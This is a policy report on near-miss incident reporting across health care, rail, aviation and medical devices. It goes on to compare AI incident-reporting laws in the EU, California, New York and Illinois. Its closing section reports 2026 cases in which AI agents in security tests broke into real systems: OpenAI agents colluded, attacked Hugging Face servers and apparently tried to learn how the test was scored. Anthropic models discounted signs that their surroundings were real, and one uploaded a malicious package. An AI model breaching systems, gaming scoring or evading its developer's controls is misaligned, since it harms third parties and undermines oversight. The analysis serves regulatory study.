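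The qualification matters because all 17 incidents with deaths or injuries came from formal inquiries, while more than half of the near misses came from drivers. Wright suggests that this could explain the three differences. Managers may be quicker to see faults in training and procedures, and drivers may not realise they have made a knowledge-based error. But the mixture of sources could also have hidden real differences. With so few injury incidents, the test could detect only large differences in a factor's share, so the other 18 factors may not have been equally common in both groups.

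The test also covers a narrow range of events. All the incidents occurred while people were driving trains for the same company, and Wright left out those caused by the public, such as motorists who misbehaved at level crossings. The results therefore support learning about train accidents from near misses with trains, but they give no reason to think that a company can prevent collisions by reducing the number of people who trip on the stairs. Wright also did not test whether removing the causes of near misses made accidents rarer.

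Later tests produced similar results. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied red-signal events on Dutch railways and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, mapped the factors that contributed to 16 serious French near misses and those that protected against harm. They found some support for the hypothesis, but suggested that the way these factors influence each other may differ between near misses, accidents and normal work. If so, two events with identical lists of causes could still develop differently.

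Woodier found several tests of the hypothesis in other industries, with mixed results, but none in health care. Whether it holds seems to depend on the kind of incident. It is most plausible when the near miss and the harmful incident follow the same path almost to the end, as when the only difference is whether a nurse notices that a bag of blood is for another patient.

Even if near misses and accidents have different causes, near misses can also show how people stop an error from causing harm. Barach and Small count this as an advantage over studying accidents, in which people tried to prevent the harm and failed, or didn't try. A hospital that learns how nurses catch mislabelled blood could make that check more reliable, even if it never finds out why the labels are wrong.

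### Whether harm falls

Woodier and two colleagues looked for evidence that learning from near misses makes patients safer. Their scoping review, *The value of learning from near misses to improve patient safety* (2023), included 19 of the 4,745 articles they found, and only one of the 19 was a randomised trial. According to Woodier's thesis, several articles claimed that harm had fallen, but their authors had usually measured a fall in near misses and assumed that harm would fall too. Some drew this conclusion even though the events they had reduced had not previously caused harm.

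The trial, by Adelman and colleagues, tested extra verification steps in an electronic ordering system, meant to stop clinicians from ordering treatment for the wrong patient. The researchers looked for orders that a clinician withdrew and then placed again for someone else, a sign that the clinician had noticed the mistake. The extra steps significantly reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order. This is good evidence that near misses can show whether a safeguard works, and they are common enough for a trial to detect the difference. But the trial did not show that fewer patients came to harm. The researchers also identified the near misses from the ordering system's data, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of asking staff to write reports.

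How hospitals responded to near-miss reports may partly explain the lack of results. Woodier found that hospitals often wrote or revised a policy, which is among the weaker ways to prevent an error because people still have to remember and follow it. None of the actions in the review removed a hazard completely or replaced it with something safer. Some hospitals changed their technology, but the new features often still needed a person to respond correctly.

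Woodier also found little proof that near-miss reporting improves safety in aviation and other industries, which advocates of near-miss reporting in hospitals often cite. This part of the research covered 108 articles and 35 interviews with people in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. Everyone interviewed believed that learning from near misses had improved safety or would improve it. A few gave examples, but Woodier could not separate the effect of learning from near misses from that of other information the companies had used.

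Woodier then searched for studies from before 2000 and again found little proof. A 1999 review did include a case in which accidents fell as near-miss reports rose, then increased when attention to near misses slackened. An effective reporting scheme would produce this pattern, but so could a general safety drive. The review cited Heinrich and Bird to explain the fall. Hospitals have therefore justified near-miss reporting by citing other industries, where writers have relied on the triangle to justify it.

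Near-miss reporting may have an effect despite the lack of proof. Harm that did not happen is difficult to measure, and Wright notes that companies usually make several changes at once, each of which may take an unknown time to work. Woodier finds somewhat better evidence for safety management systems, the organised policies, risk assessments and checks to which near-miss reports contribute. A 2012 review of 19 transport studies concluded that organisations with established, certified systems had fewer accidents. How much near-miss reports contributed to this difference is unclear, and safer companies may also be more likely to seek certification.

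### Too many reports, and the wrong ones

A scheme that invites reports of near misses may receive more than it can handle. NASA's aviation reporting system received about 408 reports per working day in 2023. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* quotes a WHO warning that asking people to report every error could bring in an overwhelming number of reports.

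One answer is to read every report but investigate only some. Wright recommends clear rules for choosing which events to study in depth, based on what could have happened rather than what did. Analysts would classify the rest by cause and look for patterns. NASA screens incoming reports for urgent information and passes it on quickly after removing the names. These methods save analysts' time, but a nurse still has to stop and fill in a form. Some railway companies ask for only a few details at first and get the rest by telephone, so staff give a full account only when somebody wants to pursue the case.

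A related worry is that trivial reports will bury serious ones. CIRAS received 555 reports from Wright's railway company in five years, and 361 of them were about continuing problems rather than particular events. These may have been useful to the company, but an analyst looking for signs of the next collision would have had to read through them. Sorting reports by potential severity should help if the analyst can recognise the danger from a short description. That is easy when a train passes a red signal, but much harder with a new kind of failure, which will look trivial because it has never hurt anyone.

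Harm also attracts more attention than near misses do. Everyone Woodier interviewed agreed that it is the main reason people report events and act on them. Hospitals feel they owe injured patients an explanation, but after a near miss nobody is waiting for one. One English health organisation did investigate a near miss thoroughly, but it did so because the event resembled an earlier serious case.

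### Near misses that look like successes

A more troubling objection is that near misses can make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk at Georgetown University, found in experiments that people tend to see a near miss as a success rather than a sign that something is wrong. Woodier, citing further work by them and their colleagues, warns that people who see near misses as evidence of resilience may make riskier decisions.

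Georgetown University gives the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off a runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, but the runway was relatively short for their aircraft. Earlier landings like this might have served as warnings, but they had made the approach seem safe.

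*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether American airlines learned from near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. According to Madsen, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before.

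This study is some of the best evidence that near misses can lead to safer operations, because it does not infer the improvement from the triangle. It is still observational, and it examines what airlines learned from near misses rather than whether a particular reporting system helped them. The airlines learned mainly about dangers already familiar from earlier accidents, which is awkward for supporters of near-miss reporting, who hope it will reveal dangers before anyone dies from them.

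The risk of complacency is not a good reason to stop collecting reports, since a pilot can draw the wrong lesson from a lucky landing whether or not anyone writes it down. A report at least gives someone else the chance to see the event differently. But the wording matters. Many American hospitals run "good catch" programmes that praise staff for stopping an error, and some evidence suggests this encourages reporting, but people in other industries told Woodier they were wary of presenting near misses as good news. Woodier also cites a 2021 study in which people were more willing to report something that "almost happened" than something that "could have happened". A hospital could reasonably thank the nurse who noticed the wrong blood and still treat the event as a failure of its checks.

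### The aviation model and AI

In 2023, Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that AI needs a near-miss reporting system like aviation's. Existing lists of AI incidents rely on media reports, which Shrishak says do not prevent incidents. Companies that develop or deploy AI could instead share accounts of how they averted a serious incident. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of punishment, and companies would receive incentives to take part.

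Evidence from other fields suggests that such a system could work if the near misses resembled harm that could realistically occur and reporters were protected from anyone who could punish them. Someone would also have to pick out the important reports and be able to get the underlying problems fixed. It would be sensible to measure harm separately, so that the system did not have to be judged by how many reports it received.

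AI is likely to meet the first of these conditions in some cases. Many customers may use the same model, so a failure that one of them catches could injure another an hour later. Shared causes are more plausible here than between two hospitals with different staff and equipment. However, harm also depends on how each customer uses the model and what safeguards are in place. To find out how far the causes match, researchers would need a comparison like Wright's, preferably with the same investigators examining both the near misses and the harmful incidents.

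Aviation's protections for people who report would be harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it has the power to suspend their certificates. An AI developer may fear lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers more than a fine, and a regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not remove those risks. Removing names may not work well either. There are very many pilots but only a few companies with the most advanced models, so a report's technical details could reveal which company sent it. Shrishak is right that companies would need incentives, but the ones used in aviation would probably not be enough. Individual employees might also need a way to report, as pilots and mechanics have, because a company could decide it was safest to say nothing.

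Acting on reports may be easier in AI than in aviation, since a developer can often change a model for all its users at once. But a neutral body like NASA could only pass on a warning, and the developer would still have to decide that the problem was worth fixing. The airline study suggests that companies do this best when the danger is already familiar. Many kinds of AI failure have not yet caused a well-known accident, so developers could easily dismiss near misses of those kinds as odd but harmless behaviour. Analysts at an AI reporting system would therefore need to work out what each unfamiliar failure could have led to, and explain it well enough to persuade developers to act before an accident happened.

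## What happened when health systems changed what must be reported?

Denmark has tried both a very broad reporting duty and a narrower one. From January 1, 2004, hospital staff had to report incidents that harmed a patient or could have done so. In 2009 and 2010, Denmark extended the duty to general practice, municipal care, ambulance services and pharmacies. The national patient safety authority, Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed, wrote in a consultation letter (*Ekstern høring over udkast til bekendtgørelse om rapportering af utilsigtede hændelser*) that the extension had brought in a very large number of reports and tied up considerable administrative resources.

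Denmark, a country of about six million people, recorded 326,416 reports in 2021, according to Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed's annual report, *Dansk Patientsikkerhedsdatabase årsberetning 2021* (2022). The annual report also gives figures for each type of event, which can be added up to show where the reports came from.

| Sector | Reports in 2021 | Share of total | Medication events, as a share of the sector's reports |
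|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal care, such as care homes and home nursing | about 263,500 | 81% | 68% |
| Public hospitals | about 46,500 | 14% | 26% |
| General practice, pharmacies, ambulances and similar services | about 15,000 | 5% | 53% |
| Private hospitals and hospices | about 1,400 | under 1% | 28% |

Just over half of the 326,416 reports were batch reports, a simplified type of report for municipal care. They cover only falls and missed medicines that caused no harm or mild harm. Staff mark these events on a paper form at their workplace and send the results to the database once a month, according to a timeline from the Danish Society for Patient Safety (Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed, 2024). Any other event needs its own report.

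Batch reports rose by about 52% between 2020 and 2021, while individual reports fell to 156,790, partly because staff had started reporting some events in batches instead of individually. The authority thinks the easier method also led staff to report more. Batch reports account for part of the 11% rise in the national total that year. A monthly tally includes little detail about how each event happened, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is asking a care worker to write an account of every missed tablet.

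The reports did lead to some changes. After the authority analysed incidents involving methotrexate, a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, the shared national medication record gained an automatic warning for doctors who prescribe too much of it. Reports also influenced the labelling of slow-release oxycodone, so that staff could more easily tell it from the fast-acting tablets. Neither change probably depended on receiving hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

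### Denmark's 2023 threshold

Working groups from the municipalities and regions drafted a new reporting duty with the authority in 2019. More than 100 clinical units tried it between March and December 2020, along with shorter forms and a new severity scale. The evaluation consisted of surveys and focus groups, in which the people who filed and handled reports were positive about the changes. It does not show whether a narrower duty would leave anything important unreported.

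The new duty took effect on July 1, 2023. Under the legal order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om rapportering af utilsigtede hændelser i sundhedsvæsenet m.v*, health professionals must report an incident within seven days if it meets any of three conditions:

- it caused or contributed to serious or fatal consequences for the patient;
- it could have had such consequences, or still could;
- the person reporting it thinks it could contribute to learning and safer care, even though the consequences were not serious and could not have been.

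The first two conditions separate actual from possible consequences. If a nurse catches a tenfold overdose of methotrexate before the patient swallows it, the patient is unharmed but could have died, so the nurse has to report it. If a care home resident misses one vitamin tablet, neither the actual nor the possible consequence is serious, and staff need to report it only if they see something to learn. Whether a Danish near miss is reportable therefore depends on its potential severity, which England's harm scale and the NCC MERP index leave out.

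The third condition is an odd legal duty because a person can breach it only after deciding that the event was worth reporting, which makes reporting under it closer to voluntary. The order also kept the old, broad definition of an incident, so staff could continue reporting as before if they wanted to.

### Hospital reports before and after

Public hospitals give the clearest comparison, because batch reports dominate the municipal figures. Hospitals filed about 46,500 reports in 2021, two years before Denmark narrowed the duty to report. They filed 48,976 in 2024 and 48,875 in 2025, according to Odense University Hospital's annual reports (OUH's *Årsrapport for patientsikkerhed 2024*; OUH (2026)). Both later totals are about 5% higher than the 2021 figure.

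The number of reports Odense received fell from 5,069 in 2023 to 4,798 in 2024 and 4,452 in 2025. The hospital suggested that the narrower duty might explain the first fall. But the same duty applied to every Danish hospital, and the national total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, while Odense's fell by 7%. A local cause seems at least as likely. Odense's departments found during safety walkrounds in 2025 that staff were unsure when and how to report, even though a reform two years earlier was meant to make the duty clearer.

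The national comparison has weaknesses too. It skips 2022 and 2023, so reports could have risen and then fallen when the duty changed. The shorter form, introduced in January 2022, probably encouraged reporting, which could have hidden a drop caused by the new threshold. Covid-19 disrupted hospital work in 2021, and the number of patients may have changed since. The authority had also begun counting reports by the date staff filed them instead of the date the case was closed, so earlier annual reports cannot be used to extend the series backwards.

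Severity is even harder to compare, because the old scale had five levels and the new one has four, with "none" and "unknown" combined. According to the national hospital figures in Odense's report for 2025, 62.7% of incidents were in that combined level, 33% involved minor or moderate harm, 3.7% serious harm and 0.7% death. Before the reform, most reports were also about events with no harm or mild harm. The reporting duty puts serious events first, but most reports still don't involve serious harm. The duty wasn't meant to change that, since a near miss that could have killed someone belongs in the 62.7%. Because "none" and "unknown" are combined, it is impossible to tell how many reports were about such near misses.

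The reform seems to have changed hospital reporting very little. It could have had a much larger effect in municipal care, where most reports concerned medicines and falls, but the hospital figures do not show whether it did.

### The plan to abolish the duty

In autumn 2024 the Danish government proposed to drop the reporting scheme. The database was among the cuts in a plan to remove 1,000 full-time state posts, according to the annual report of Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed (2025). The nurses' organisation, Dansk Sygeplejeråd, agreed that the government should look for unnecessary administration to cut, but objected that ending the duty to report and the protection from sanctions would harm patient safety.

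Much of the opposition was about that protection. In its response to the proposal, Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed (2024) argued that staff report because they can do so without sanctions, and that openness about mistakes would slowly disappear without the protection. In Danske Regioner's response on the scheme, the regions, which run the hospitals, also called confidentiality and freedom from sanctions a decisive condition for reporting. A union leader who represents care workers, quoted in Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed's *Patientsikkerhed i forandringens tid* (2026), said that the scheme was the only way her members could report without fear. Their reports come from the sector that produced most of the total.

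According to Folketinget, the health ministry agreed on October 2, 2024, that the regions would take over the reporting scheme from May 1, 2025, and the minister told parliament that the scheme had been a success. The bill did not change the duty to report, and the replacement order published by Retsinformation repeats the three conditions word for word. The main difference is that anonymised reports now go to a council chosen by the regions rather than to the state authority.

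A scheme that collects so many reports is an obvious target for anyone trying to cut administrative work, and its benefits are hard to see. The authority had admitted in its report for 2021 that health workers may find it almost impossible to connect a change in a large computer system with a report filed long before. An AI regulator that asked for reports of everything could face the same complaint, with less time to win supporters willing to defend it.

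### The case against catch-all criteria

Carl Macrae, who has studied incident reporting in aviation and health care, criticised broad thresholds in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). Macrae argued that hospitals had copied reporting from aviation but misunderstood how it worked, and had come to treat a large number of reports as an achievement. If staff must report anything that did or could cause harm, the database fills with problems everyone already knows about. Macrae wanted reporting to focus on events that reveal serious or poorly understood risks, and organisations to put more effort into investigating them.

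This argument is persuasive about analysts but less so about the people who file reports, because they have to recognise which events are revealing. The nurses in Hewitt and Chreim's study who kept opening dry alcohol swabs did not think they had found a new risk. Denmark's third condition depends on the same judgement. But it only adds to what the other two make reportable, so someone who misjudges what a near miss could teach must still report it if it could have been fatal.

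*International recommendations for national patient safety incident reporting systems* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2017) used a Delphi survey of experts to produce 40 recommendations. The experts agreed that reports should not be used to track the rate of harm over time or to compare the safety of hospitals. They saw clear benefits from a national system for medication errors, device failures, infections caught in hospital and "never events", because these often need national solutions. Hospitals would be responsible for solving their own problems and could then share their solutions.

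That amounts to setting the threshold by who can fix the problem, which neither Denmark nor Macrae quite proposes. A hospital can reorganise its own medicine round, but only a national body could add the methotrexate warning to the shared record. The distinction also applies well to AI. A firm that gave its chatbot the wrong opening hours can correct them itself, but only the developer can fix a fault in the underlying model, and the developer may not hear about it unless somebody outside the firm collects reports.

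### Fixed lists of events

A regulator can avoid much of this judgement by listing the events that must be reported. In the United States, the National Quality Forum published a list of 27 *serious reportable events* in 2002, and the 2011 version had 29. The list includes surgery on the wrong part of the body, an object left inside a patient after an operation, and death or serious injury from a medication error. To qualify, an event had to be serious, largely preventable and clearly identifiable. Several states based their mandatory reporting on the list.

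Some entries on the list require death or serious injury, but surgery on the wrong site counts whatever the result. A list can therefore include no-harm incidents without anyone having to estimate what might have happened. But a list cannot make hospitals comply, and HHS OIG found that they failed to report most of the events that states required them to report.

England introduced its list of *never events* in 2009. NHS England's policy describes them as serious incidents that are wholly preventable because national guidance provides strong barriers that every hospital should have in place. Each type must have the potential to cause serious harm or death, but a case counts even if the patient was unhurt. For example, a hospital must report surgery on the wrong knee however well the patient recovers.

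The list grew from eight types of event in 2009 to 25 in 2011, then shrank to 14 in 2015. In 2021 NHS England removed extraction of the wrong tooth because the barriers against it were not strong enough. The annual count then excluded those cases, although dentists were still making the mistake. In the same year, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated patient safety problems across England, concluded that several other types also lacked strong barriers and that NHS England should revise the list. In 2024 NHS England consulted on whether to keep the framework.

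The underlying problem is that the definition combines two tests. An event must be serious and easy to recognise, which makes it suitable for reporting. It must also be something the hospital could certainly have prevented, which turns every report into an admission of failure. An AI rule could list reportable events without requiring that they be preventable, because a regulator may want to hear about an agent that copied itself to an outside server even if no one yet knows how to prevent it.

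Countries have also chosen different reportable events and different names for them. *An International Perspective on Definitions and Terminology Used to Describe Serious Reportable Patient Safety Incidents* (Hegarty et al., 2021) reviewed 50 publications and found that terminology varied widely. Some countries used "never events", while others used "serious reportable events" or "always review and report". But the definitions had common features: the incidents were largely preventable, offered important lessons, caused or could cause serious harm, were practical to identify and measure, and might happen again. The variation makes it hard to compare countries, or to learn from a rare event that each country has seen only once.

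The larger weakness for AI is that a list can include only failures that somebody has already thought of. Wrong-side surgery is a well-known error, but an AI model may fail next year in a way that is not on any list. A list for AI would also need a general category for unlisted events and a way to add new ones quickly.

### England separates reporting from investigation

The threshold for reporting an event often also determines whether it is investigated. Under England's 2015 Serious Incident Framework, a hospital had to declare any event that met the definition of a serious incident and normally complete an investigation within 60 working days. Staff could therefore spend time arguing about whether an event was "serious", and a hospital with several similar falls might have to investigate each one and reach the same conclusions every time.

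NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022, and expected hospitals to adopt it by autumn 2023. The new framework abolished the separate category of serious incidents. Each organisation now uses its own incidents, complaints and other safety data to write a plan for which kinds of event it will investigate and how it will respond to the rest. A hospital that already understands why its patients fall can review the next fall in a short team discussion and spend its time on making improvements. It might fully investigate a near miss that nobody can explain.

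Some events still require an investigation, including never events and deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. Staff should still record other incidents. The reform therefore changed what hospitals do with reports more than what goes into the database.

Hospitals choose which reports to investigate even where the rules do not say so as openly. Odense University Hospital carried out 40 root cause analyses in 2025 against 4,452 reports, fewer than one per hundred. England's framework makes hospitals explain such choices in advance, which is an improvement, but it also leaves them room to avoid uncomfortable subjects. The case for the change rests more on dissatisfaction with the old investigations than on evidence that the new approach prevents harm. An AI regulator can have a low threshold for reports without a large number of investigations, provided the law sets the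 requirements for reporting and investigation separately.

### Potential harm in medical device rules

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report some failures that hurt nobody. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction if the device, or a similar one they sell, would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm "if the malfunction were to recur".

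Asking what would happen if a malfunction recurred reduces the role of luck in deciding what gets reported. Suppose an infusion pump delivers a hundred times the correct dose during a test, with no patient attached. The manufacturer must consider what the same fault would probably do next time, rather than how close this event came to hurting someone. Once a malfunction has led to a death or serious injury, the FDA also presumes that it is reportable, which keeps a company from treating each later case as harmless. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so the manufacturer has to judge potential harm. It knows the most about the device and has the most to lose from a bad judgement.

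The European Union's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has a similar effect with different wording. Its definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction, a side effect or inadequate information from the manufacturer that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. Manufacturers normally have 15 days to report, but ten after a death and two for a public health threat. "Might" is an easier test to meet than the American "likely". The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident omits both "might" phrases.

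Both systems also allow batch reporting. The EU lets manufacturers send periodic summaries of similar incidents if the national authority agrees and either the cause has been found or the problem is common and well documented. The FDA accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions for many types of device. Batch reporting saves work in the same way as the Danish paper forms, but it can also hide risks. Christina Jewett's *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) revealed that, under an earlier American programme, manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to a repository that the public could not see. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one, so a surgeon who checked the public figures would have badly underestimated the risk.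 The FDA closed the programme later in 2019 and released the old reports.

### What device reports reveal about AI

The FDA has authorised many devices that use machine learning, most of them for reading medical images, so its database is an early test of how a potential-harm threshold works for AI. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 events involving such devices that reached the database between 2015 and October 2021. Only 16% described actual harm, so a rule limited to harm would have excluded most of the events. Another 66% were hazards with the potential to harm, and 4% were near misses in which somebody intervened.

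Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events, so the trouble often did not begin with the algorithm. Problems with how people used a device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. An analyst who looked only at the most common reports might have missed the problems more likely to involve harm. Problems of use may also be underreported, because a manufacturer can probably notice a faulty image file more easily than it can notice a doctor trusting the software too much.

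Reports also often lack the facts needed to tell whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. The reviewers judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI, but 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to decide. The form did not require the person filing it to distinguish an error by the model from an ordinary device fault, such as a broken cable.

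*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports for about 950 devices and found further gaps in reporting. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and it seems unlikely that the others almost never failed. The database sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. These categories suit a pump that stops better than a diagnostic model that gradually becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. Each output may look normal, no component has broken, and a doctor who sees one wrong answer has little reason to call it a malfunction. The American threshold would cover this kind of failure if someone recognised it, but recognising it requires a comparison across many patients, which neither the doctor nor the reporting form provides.

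## What do AI laws require to be reported, and would they have covered the 2026 break-ins?

Medical device rules make manufacturers report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, because the same fault could injure someone next time. The main AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. In two sets of events in 2026, AI agents taking security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody was physically injured, and it is doubtful whether any AI law then in force required either company to tell a regulator.

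### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, which use the same definition. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
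- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" lets the test cover a wide range of causes, so a doctor's bad decision based on faulty software could count. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the test is based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, as does the OECD's definition of an incident.

Article 73 applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, or in some regulated products. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

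Companies do not yet have to file these reports. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice contains only drafts of the guidance and reporting form, which were open for comment until November 7, 2025, and gives August 2026 as the start date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 covers only those systems, so it should not apply before December 2, 2027.

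The draft guidance would not have settled whether the break-ins had to be reported anyway, because it expressly leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). Under that article, providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

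The Act sets no deadline in days for this, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code requires companies to track, document and report relevant information and to correct the problem, throughout a model's life and not only after release. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

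Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them. A company that signs the Code therefore accepts that a breach can be reportable in its own right. However, the AI Office might struggle to penalise a company for withholding a report that the Act itself does not require.

The office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the office can now also demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. TNW put the unit's staff at 36 when these powers began, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even the larger team would be small for analysing a broad range of reports.

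### California's four categories

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they have released it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

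If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition, so an incident in which an agent nearly shut down a hospital's ventilators would not be reportable for that reason alone.

One of the definition's four categories is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. This category also covers changing or stealing the weights, but in every case only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this clause unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

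Loss of control of a model is likewise reportable only if it injures someone. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so if an agent ignored an instruction to stop and injured someone, people could disagree about whether that counted.

Another clause covers harm that results when a *catastrophic risk* materialises. To meet that definition, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

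- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This list of conduct is well chosen, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents closely fits the last two entries. The problem is how much harm must occur before reporting is required. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that if the duty is limited to mass casualties and enormous damage, governments will learn only what they would already know.

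Only the clause on deception can cover an event that harmed nobody. It applies if a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause might cover a model that alters its developer's logs during ordinary coding work to hide its preparations for cyberattacks on power stations.

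SB 53 only requires the state's form to ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A summary could mention an escaped agent, but the law does not require it to list incidents.

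The state must review its definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The required review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident," so the legislature would have to take that up on its own.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition word for word, according to Arnold and Llerena. An earlier version of the New York law had its own definition, with a threshold of 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but neither applies to an event that does not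 meet the definition.

The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who reads internal records might find events that a company had decided were not reportable, much as physicians reading hospital notes found harm that nobody had reported.

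Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision fits the 2026 break-ins well, but it would not itself require developers to report them.

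| Regime | Who must report | To whom and how soon | Harm that did not happen | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, in 2, 10 or 15 days | Not covered | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, without undue delay | Not covered | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
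| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | AI Office, in 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | A breach has its own deadline | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days; a suitable authority in 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The state, in 72 hours | As in California | Starts January 1, 2027 |
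| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | A state agency | As in California | Starts in January 2027 |

### The two sets of break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections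 of code.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

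Most of the definitions are easy to apply to these events, and two leave real room for argument.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Not reportable: no high-risk system, and the duty had not started | Not reportable, for the same reasons |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Arguable | Arguable |
| California, stolen weights | Not reportable: no injury | Not reportable: no injury |
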